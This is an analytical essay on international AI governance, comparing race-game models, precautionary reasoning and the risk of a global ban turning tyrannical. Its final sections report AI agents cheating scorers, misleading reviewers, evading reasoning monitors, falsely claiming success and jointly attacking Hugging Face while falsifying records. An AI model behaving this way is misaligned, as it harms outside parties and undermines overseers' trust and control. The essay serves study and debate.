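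*The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, 2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, accepts that major powers still seem to see more benefit than danger in racing. The paper argues that their estimate of C is rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the national AI safety institutes founded since 2023. But people can worry about AI without changing what their government expects to gain by winning. Trump refused to slow development in September 2026, after all of that evidence had appeared.

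### Racing at a loss

A bigger catastrophe makes states more cautious in that model. It has no such effect in the model of Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where two rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

Leader: π × V − (1 − π) × C − I

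Follower: −(1 − π) × C

Here π is the chance that the system is aligned, V is the value of winning, I is the cost of deployment, and C is again the cost of catastrophe. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better whenever π × V exceeds I, however large C is.

Suppose π is 0.85, V is 1 and I is 0.1. If C is 10, the leader can expect −0.75 and the follower −1.5. If C is 100, they can expect −14.25 and −15. Leading is better by 0.75 in both cases, so each state rushes to deploy a system it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls the range of values of V for which this happens the "suicide region". With C at 10, it runs from about 0.12 to 1.88, and it widens as C grows.

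Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if a state believes its own system is safer. Suppose it thinks its system has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's has an 85 per cent chance. Deploying first then also seems to reduce everyone's risk by 5 percentage points, which adds 0.5 to the benefit of leading when C is 10, and 5 when C is 100. Both rivals can believe their own system is safer, although they can't both be right.

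The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about whether a state's restraint lowers the danger. In Tan's model, the rival is already accelerating and will deploy if the first state waits, so waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. The model has no outcome in which neither state deploys. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states that race face a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk falls to about 12 per cent if one pauses and to zero if both do.

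Tan's game leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys, and adding it brings the models much closer together. Suppose each state gets 0 in that case. In the example where C is 10, a state that expects its rival to wait should also wait, since 0 is better than −0.75. A state that expects its rival to deploy should still try to go first, so the "suicide region" becomes a trust game. Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war does deter it.

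Which model fits may depend on how far the race has progressed. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose their strategies at the start, and finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first. Tan distinguishes his model from theirs by assuming that the race is already under way. That assumption is reasonable if a rival's system is days from deployment, but if the rival has yet to build the data centres, a treaty could still change whether it deploys. Tan also assumes that more time for safety research makes AI safer, but he compares leading and following at a single moment, so a state in his model never weighs deploying now against deploying a safer system later.

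Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. He would rather change them, for instance with a treaty that shares the winner's gains. In the example with C at 10, the follower would need about 48 per cent of the prize before the leader had reason to wait as long as would be best for both. Sharing the gains amounts to lowering W, but if the winner gains complete dominance over its rival, no one can make it share.

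### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper draws three conclusions from these beliefs.

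The first is that a race could start a war. As in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, China would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The project might stay secret, but spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and the necessary data centres would be hard to hide.
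- China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

The second conclusion is that losing control becomes worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Such an advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene, and a sudden jump leaves little time to develop controls. The third is that the few people who directed the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so an American victory could end American democracy.

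Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust game, because neither state would want superintelligence if it believed the other would hold back. They claim that this follows if the three dangers are "non-negligible". That is too quick, because a decisive advantage raises the prize as well as the danger. They also assume that a state considers being at an enemy's mercy as bad as human extinction. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, that means W is 1 and C is 0, and two equal states with σ at 0.1 will both race. For the same gain in speed, racing would have to carry a 39 per cent risk of disaster before a mutual pause could hold. Someone who counts war and tyranny as well as loss of control might think the risk is that high, but Katzke and Futerman do not estimate it.

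One of their own examples shows how a rational state might still build. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It should then build, because that is the smaller risk. But if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent, it should not build. So even for a government that accepts every danger on the list, the argument against racing depends on what it expects its rival to do.

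### Is a pause always the worse choice?

Some opponents on online forums argue that a pause is a dominated strategy, one that no rational state could choose however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. In the theory of repeated games, rivals cooperate because cheating today would lose them the benefits of cooperation later. But the first state to build superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage, these opponents argue, and would then no longer need its rivals to cooperate. Since no state can be certain that its rival isn't cheating, they say each should choose the option with the least regret in the worst case. They think a state would have the most regret if it paused while a rival gained that advantage.

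The first part of this argument applies to a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is worthwhile only if the states expect to play again. In a trust game, states can rationally cooperate even if they play only once, because a state that races while its rival holds back does worse than if it had held back too. The argument also requires that winning everything be worth having after allowing for catastrophe, and whether it is depends on C.

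The regret rule can also favour pausing. For the two equal states in the earlier table, with C at 5, a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.43 when it could have had −0.33, a regret of about 0.11. A state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.08 when it could have had 0.50, a regret of 0.42, so the rule favours pausing. At a C of 2, the two regrets are 0.19 and 0.05, and the rule favours racing. The switch comes at a C of about 2.9 for these states, so whether pausing is the wrong choice depends on the danger.

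These opponents have a better point when they argue that the states most tempted to break a pause would be those that worry least about safety. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that sets C low behaves this way.

### Companies, elections, other states and mistaken beliefs

All these models treat a country as a single decision-maker with one set of interests, but leaders also have electoral and personal interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues note that a US president on a four-year cycle may put short-term gains before the country's long-term interest. Bostrom's argument for an early launch can also be applied to the few people who decide. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might count a greatly extended life as part of the prize.

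Companies can face a prisoner's dilemma even if their government does not. Each American developer may fear losing customers to the others if it slows down, even though all of them would prefer a slower pace. Their government could solve that problem with a law, without China's consent. Abraham and colleagues leave companies' tactics out of their model and assume that countries guide the choice between speed and caution. But in 2026 several American companies asked for a slower pace and the US president refused, so anyone who models each country as a single player has to choose whose preferences to use.

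Other states could also upset a pause between the two leaders. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding competitors would make a moratorium rational in fewer situations. If the United States and China both stopped, a third country with enough chips would be in the laggard's position. It would have a small chance of winning and could improve that chance by racing. Tan expects his result to hold with any number of players, since they would all suffer the same catastrophe.

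Finally, each model assumes that both states know the payoffs. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* disputed that China is racing towards superintelligence, and argued from its planning documents that it favours the spread of cheap models and the use of AI in industry. If the reader is right, the race might rest on an American mistake. In the trust game with C at 5, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 20 per cent likely to pause. An American government that put the chance at 10 per cent would race even if China were willing to pause, and China would then have good reason to race too.

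## Does precaution favour a global regime or count against it?

A government that can't tell how dangerous AI is, or what its rivals intend, may decide simply to be careful. The precautionary principle turns this instinct into a rule for dealing with uncertain risks, and both sides of the debate can appeal to it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes two versions:

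- The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.
- The strong version appears in the Wingspread Declaration, which came out of a 1998 meeting of environmentalists. If an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

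Few people on either side need to reject the weak version of the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for proof that AI could cause a disaster but need take only cost-effective measures. An incident-reporting channel probably qualifies because it costs so little. People disagree about whether a cap on training also qualifies.

The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence is closer to the strong version of the precautionary principle, because the ban in effect puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence.

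### When every option is dangerous

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. Suppose developers must prove that superintelligence is safe before they build it. Nobody can do that today, so they would be barred from building it. But the drafters of a treaty to stop them worldwide can't prove that no government will ever turn the powers it grants against its own people. A government that prefers to do nothing would have to prove that a race is safe. If everyone bears the same burden of proof, the principle rules out all three choices.

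Sunstein thinks people still find the precautionary principle helpful because they notice only some of the risks. They fear dangers that come easily to mind, and they dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value. Many also assume that nature is kind, so a world without a new technology looks safer than it is. These habits can distort judgement on both sides of the AI debate. Tyranny may be easier to imagine than a superintelligence, because totalitarian states have existed within living memory and nobody has seen a superintelligence. But the deaths AI might cause may also feel more real than the deaths it might prevent.

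Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version allows some risk and takes account of trade-offs. Its purpose is to make firms research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This is a good argument for making AI companies test each model, since they know most about it and profit from selling it. It helps less in deciding whether to have a treaty, because no advance testing could show how governments would use a treaty's powers decades later.

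### Target risks and countervailing risks

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener proposed a more practical method in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). They distinguish a measure's target risk, which is the danger it aims to reduce, from its countervailing risks, which are the dangers it creates. If someone takes aspirin for a headache, the headache is the target risk and a stomach ulcer is a countervailing risk. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether they are of the same kind as the target risk and whether they affect the same people.

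In the case of a training cap like the one in MIRI's draft, the target risk is that someone loses control of a superintelligence. The cap could create countervailing risks of all four types:

| Type | Danger | People affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | A covert project builds a superintelligence with less care than the open projects it replaces |
| Substitution | Different | Same | People live longer with diseases and weapons that better AI could have countered |
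| Transfer | Same | Different | A later generation faces a dangerous launch instead of this one |
| Transformation | Different | Different | A government uses its new powers over computing against dissidents |

An offset lowers r, the share of the harm that the agreement prevents. Substitution and transformation add to H, the harm that the agreement causes. A transfer may do neither, but it still matters to anyone who cares which generation bears the risk.

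Bostrom describes an extreme offset, in which a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware. A cap meant to keep AI under control would then have made it ungovernable. MIRI's drafters want to ban research into better algorithms and chips partly for this reason. But that ban would increase the risk of transformation, because authorities would have to watch researchers as well as data centres.

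Graham and Wiener also advise looking for measures that reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risks. One candidate is a tamper-resistant mechanism on each chip that detects whether the chip is training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect such mechanisms to allow wider use of AI with fewer inspections, but they think current versions probably have security flaws, so inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first.

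### How the remedy could become the catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known argument that world government could be worse than the dangers it was supposed to prevent. He wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom co-edited. In extracts from a draft, published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asked why totalitarian regimes had not lasted longer. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China softened after their leaders died. His explanation has four steps:

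1. A regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders remains committed to it.
2. Leaders lose that commitment when they can compare their own country with freer ones.
3. A regime that cuts its future leaders off from the outside world falls dangerously behind its rivals.
4. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand (quoted in Econlib 2008). Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. His chapter also puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25 per cent if it falls to one.

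People harmed by a world government's policies also could not "vote with their feet", as *The Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out. Emigration lets some people escape a bad government, and the prospect of losing them can restrain it. But a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that draws on Caplan's chapter puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far below 50 per cent, even if a world government forms.

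Caplan feared that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for such a government. Peter Thiel applied this worry to AI in a 2025 *New York Times* interview. He described a world authority that controls all computers and records every keystroke so that nobody can program a dangerous AI, and wondered whether that would be worse than the original problem. The surveillance might also never end. Wartime powers can end with the war, but the knowledge of how to build AI would remain, so officials could always argue that someone might be cheating.

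Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on banned topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This monitoring would fall far short of recording every keystroke, but it would have to last as long as the ban.

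Bostrom worries that a ban on superintelligence could become permanent even if nobody wants power. If the people who decide when to launch it are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few decades will suit them. By then, others like them will have taken over, with their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but is more concerned about an international body with broad discretion over timing.

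The conditions for lifting MIRI's ban would leave much room for such discretion. They might include years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues add that leaders may also want to solve problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power first. Some of these problems have existed for centuries, so a government that wanted to keep the ban could always find one that remained unsolved.

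None of the main proposals would create a world government, however. Under MIRI's draft, every country would keep its own government, army and borders. A dissident could still flee abroad, although an AI developer could not move to another member state to train a larger model than the treaty allows. Caplan's 25 per cent therefore matters only to the extent that a treaty makes a single world government more likely. If a treaty raised that chance by 2 percentage points (an invented figure), his estimates would imply that the risk of lasting totalitarianism rises by about 0.5 percentage points.

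Caplan also thought AI posed little danger. In 2008 he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that readers who feared for their own future because of his chapter were taking him too seriously. He was comparing a small risk of tyranny with an AI risk he considered even smaller. Someone who accepts all his reasoning about totalitarian regimes but thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction could still support a treaty.

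### Could the lack of a regime be worse?

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For instance, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few murderous people could have destroyed many cities.

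Bostrom argues that a civilisation that invents a sufficiently dangerous technology, which he calls a "black ball", will almost certainly be devastated if it remains in the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, some of them destructive. Much better policing and global governance could therefore save civilisation. He acknowledges that the same powers could support a tyranny, and he does not claim that governments should build them now.

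Thiel and Bostrom describe much the same institution, but Thiel sees it as a threat and Bostrom as a possible last defence. They disagree partly about how likely a black ball is and whether anything less intrusive could contain it. A treaty on large training runs might need only limited monitoring, because such runs require thousands of specialised chips. If dangerous AI ever needed only a laptop, there would be stronger reasons both to want intrusive surveillance and to fear it.

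Scher and colleagues reply that a race carries the greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman add that a race forces projects to work quickly and in secret, which leaves the public no say. Scher and colleagues also note that governments already watch many private activities. For example, the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

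Yet MIRI's pessimism weakens the comparison. A few people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them, and MIRI expects nobody will be able to make it obey. On that view, a race is much more likely to end in extinction than in human tyranny. The argument should be more persuasive to people who expect alignment to succeed and worry about who will benefit.

Caplan's explanation of how regimes fall counts against a strict global regime, but it also gives opponents of a treaty a reason to fear the superintelligence it would prohibit. He warned against both world government and any technology that would help a regime solve the problem of succession. Superintelligence might do this by keeping a dictator alive for centuries or by enforcing a dead founder's wishes.

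Readers of his 2005 post disagreed about whether a world government would be easier or harder to corrupt. One argued that a would-be despot would lack the foreign enemy that despots use to justify emergency powers. Another doubted that any constitution would restrain officials whose subjects had nowhere else to go. Officials of a regime against dangerous AI might have a substitute for the foreign enemy, since they could always warn of a hidden laboratory.

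### Worst case, expected value and open options

Which policy is most cautious depends on the decision rule a government uses. The table below shows the chance that each of three policies ends in each of three lasting disasters, using invented figures. Permanent relinquishment means that people never build superintelligence, even after they could do so safely.

| Policy | Extinction | Lasting tyranny | Permanent relinquishment | Any of the three |
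|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Cap with no end date | 3% | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| Five-year cap | 6% | 4% | 2% | 12% |

The worst-case rule, or maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Here it gives no answer, because every policy could end in extinction. John Rawls, who used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it reasonable only in special circumstances. One is that probabilities are unreliable, as they are for AI. Another is that the policy the rule selects guarantees a minimum people can accept, while the alternatives risk something intolerable, but no policy in the table guarantees such a minimum.

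A government could instead choose the policy that makes the worst outcome least likely. If it considers extinction the worst outcome, it should choose the cap with no end date. If it considers permanent tyranny worse than extinction, as some people do, it should refuse any agreement. That choice would change if the government accepted Scher and colleagues' view that a race carries the greater risk of tyranny.

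A policy's expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose extinction counts as 100 and tyranny as 60. If permanent relinquishment counts as 10, the expected harm is 11.8 with no agreement, 8.0 with the open-ended cap and 8.6 with the five-year cap. If relinquishment counts as 40, the expected harm is still 11.8 with no agreement, but it rises to 14.0 with the open-ended cap and 9.2 with the five-year cap. The open-ended cap is the best of the three policies in the first case and the worst in the second. The five-year cap becomes better than the open-ended cap once relinquishment counts for more than about 13.

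The third rule is to keep options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if one choice can't be undone and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own. This seems to favour a pause, since a government can still build superintelligence after pausing but may not be able to undo the decision to build it. But waiting is useful only if researchers learn something in the meantime and the government is still free to act on what they learn.

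Waiting to sign a treaty can also close off options. Scher and colleagues argue that as chips spread, inspectors will find it harder to locate them all, and that once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors will also have to monitor its use. A government that wants to keep the option of stopping AI development may therefore have to act before it knows whether stopping is necessary, though the agency it creates may be hard to dissolve.

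"Avoid the irreversible" doesn't settle the matter either, because a government has to decide whose losses count before it can decide which losses are irreversible. Extinction is the hardest outcome to reverse. A world tyranny might eventually fall, and people who gave up superintelligence could later change their minds if they still had the necessary knowledge and machines. By this measure, a ban is the least dangerous mistake. But people who die waiting for a cure can't get their lives back. A ban that lasts a century is effectively permanent for almost everyone alive today, though it may be a short delay for humanity as a whole.

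In the table, the five-year cap has the lowest total chance of a lasting disaster, but only by one percentage point. It would lose that advantage if governments could easily keep renewing it.

### Expiry dates, narrow mandates and split powers

An expiry date is the obvious protection against a permanent ban, but expiry dates have a mixed record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In 2001 the US Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance power set to expire in 2005, but kept renewing it until 2020. New START had the opposite problem because it allowed only one extension. When that extension ran out in February 2026, the treaty's limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons lapsed.

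An expiry date matters most when governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can keep the ban in force. If the ban instead expired unless both renewed it, either could end it. MIRI's rule protects against a government that becomes reckless, while an expiry date protects against one that never wants to lift the ban.

With a fixed end date, companies and governments could also stockpile chips and plan huge training runs for the day after the cap ends, which would make the restart more dangerous. One alternative is to end the cap when AI systems meet a safety standard. Bostrom considers this better than an outright ban in theory, but doubts that anyone could write sensible criteria precisely enough. Another is to have the most intrusive powers, such as interviewing researchers, expire before the cap does. That would limit abuse, but inspectors might lose a power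 they still needed.

A narrow mandate prevents an agency from extending its control elsewhere, but it would become less effective as technology improved. Suppose states capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP and left research alone. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after five years a legal training run could match one that would have needed 243 times the cap at the start. To keep the same protection, states would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. At that rate, the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips would fall below a single chip within three years.

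The drafters therefore chose a mandate that can expand. Their treaty covers only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, but its research division could change that definition as conditions changed. This would help the treaty respond to new ways of building AI, but it would also let the authority that enforces the ban influence how much the ban covers, as critics of such agencies fear.

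Splitting power between rivals helps against the danger Caplan describes, because each government would still face a competitor that could expose its abuses. MIRI's American-Chinese council has this advantage, but each member can veto inspections. Majority voting among more countries would remove that veto, though the two leading powers would be less likely to join. A split also would not protect other countries if Washington and Beijing agreed to use the treaty to keep them weak.

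Machines are easier to restore than institutions are to dismantle, but here too reversibility has a drawback. Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI chips in use under supervision. If states instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country that decided to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. The same delay would apply if the world wanted to resume development. Scher and colleagues accept having less time to respond to cheating so that people can go on using today's AI.

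## How does the difficulty of alignment change the case?

Harder alignment strengthens the case for an international regime by raising D, the harm to expect from AI without an agreement. But it can also weaken the case by lowering r, the share of that harm an agreement prevents, because a pause makes AI safer only if researchers make enough progress before it ends.

The invented figures below show the chance that people lose control of a superintelligence, depending on how long they wait before launching it.

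| How hard alignment is | Launch without a pause | Launch after 2 years | Launch after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It comes almost free | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| It yields to ordinary engineering | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| It needs years or decades of new science | 60% | 55% | 10% |
| It cannot be done | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If alignment is an engineering problem, a two-year pause lowers the risk by 7 percentage points, and extending it to 30 years removes another 2. If alignment needs new science, the danger is six times as great, but a two-year pause lowers it by only 5 points, while extending the pause to 30 years removes another 45. If alignment is impossible, waiting makes a launch no safer, and people can avoid the danger only by never launching. As alignment gets harder, the sensible agreement therefore changes from a brief, late pause to a long one, and then to a permanent ban.

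### When alignment is easy

Alignment would take almost no extra work if the training that makes an AI system useful also made it do what its operators intend. Extra time would then add hardly any protection from the AI itself, though governments could use it to decide who may control such systems and for what purposes. The remaining danger would come from people, such as terrorists or a small group controlling the only superintelligence.

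If alignment proves easy, the main reasons for having rules would be misuse and concentrated power. An incident channel and shared tests for dangerous abilities, the two lightest forms of governance, would help against misuse. Concentrated power might require inspectors, who could check that no government or company was secretly building a system loyal only to its leaders. A cap on training would be harder to justify, and it could concentrate power further if governments exempted a few favoured developers.

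If ordinary engineering can solve alignment, developers can find faults by testing and fix them, as aircraft makers do. Extra time would allow more rounds of testing and repair. Judging by Bostrom's models of fast safety progress, a pause of between a few months and two years might be enough, and it would be most useful late in development.

The main danger here is that a developer in a race skips the alignment work. Shared tests could show whether a developer had done it, and if a developer paused to do it, inspectors could confirm that its rivals had paused too. Governments would have to arrange the inspections well in advance, since negotiating them could take longer than the pause.

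### When alignment is very hard or impossible

If alignment needs years or decades of new science, two more years of testing would mostly uncover faults that nobody knows how to fix. A longer halt would give researchers a chance to develop the science. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leaders could end the agreement early if alignment turned out to be easier.

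A cap on training or a ban with conditions for lifting it would fit these circumstances. The main danger would be that the agreement broke down or governments abused it before the science was ready. A long halt could also slow the science, since MIRI's draft would keep general-purpose models close to their present abilities and researchers may need to study more capable ones.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has long argued that nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence. If he is right, delaying it would only postpone disaster. Preventing the disaster would require a permanent ban that never fails. If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails within a century is 63 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. The risk of oppressive enforcement would last as long as the ban.

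A government would find it hard to tell whether alignment was very hard or impossible. Suppose it initially thinks that alignment is three times as likely to be very hard as impossible, and that 30 years of work would have a 90 per cent chance of solving a very hard problem. If that work fails, the government should raise its probability that alignment is impossible from 25 per cent to 77 per cent. A moratorium that everyone meant to be temporary could become permanent for this good reason, as well as through the procrastination Bostrom fears.

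### Can AI do the research in time?

If AI did most of the research, a problem that would take people decades might take much less time, so even very hard alignment might need only a short pause. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on this. The first AI systems able to replace human researchers may not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. The systems would also have to be either aligned already or controlled so tightly that they did useful work even if misaligned. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely, and doubt that developers could be justifiably confident of either.

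In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested one kind of automated alignment research. They gave agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to correct in much smaller models. Four concern honesty: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The others are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, obeying instructions hidden in data, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

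Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, and proposed a training method.
2. A monitoring program checked that the method did not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the failure, and rejected the method if the model had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

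According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had published research on at least one of the failures and had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

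The comparison favoured the agents, because they could see a method's score and try again, while the people could not revise an idea after submitting it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 per cent, but the second figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human idea.

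Another experiment came closer to what a company would need, a weaker model that can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65 per cent of the gap, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But Anthropic compared the two versions on the same score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and that score covers only the ten failures. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on an index of general ability.

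Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that such successes will carry over to the hardest part of the work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where people can check the answer, from fuzzy ones that depend on judgement. Deciding whether a new system is safe is a fuzzy task, because researchers can't safely find out by releasing it and have to judge from indirect tests. AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the kinds of mistakes people miss, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

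Those mistakes may also be correlated, because copies of one model have the same training. Suppose ten safety tests would each miss a dangerous system 20 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten share a flaw that hides the danger, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 per cent. A developer who overlooked the possibility of a shared flaw would be far too confident in the test results.

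Chen and colleagues cite the same concern and limit their claims to failures people can already measure. Their results are good evidence that AI can speed up the engineering part of alignment, but weak evidence about dangers nobody yet knows how to test for, where MIRI expects the real difficulty. They also warn that harder failures may appear only when AI works on a task for days, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment might then fall behind capabilities even with automated researchers, in which case developers would still need to slow down.

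Monitoring found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted a method hoping for a luckier score, but a few had tried to mislead the reviewer. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 also found ways to exploit the scoring, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026).

### How AI systems behaved in 2026

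Developers rate the risk from misalignment in their current models as low. They publish these ratings in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* tentatively agreed that the risk remained "low".

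A low risk rating can reflect a model's limited abilities as well as good alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment. But if a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The ratings are compatible with all four levels of difficulty because they concern present models, not superintelligence.

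Tests also become less informative when models recognise them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz argued that developers are losing ground because scores have stayed similar while the tests have become more misleading. Some insiders are more worried than the ratings suggest. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning and at times could not be controlled in tests.

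Models seem to behave worst when they cannot do what people ask. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples.

Impossible tasks also played a part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and some of the tasks turned out to have no valid solution. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700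 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, and some falsified parts of the record of their actions.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

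An optimist can see the incident as bad engineering. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents wanted a passing score, not power, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The falsified records the investigators found were small tests and easy to notice. Developers can remove impossible tasks and build better barriers between agents. OpenAI has since paused some training and shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, so developers sometimes hold back after a warning.

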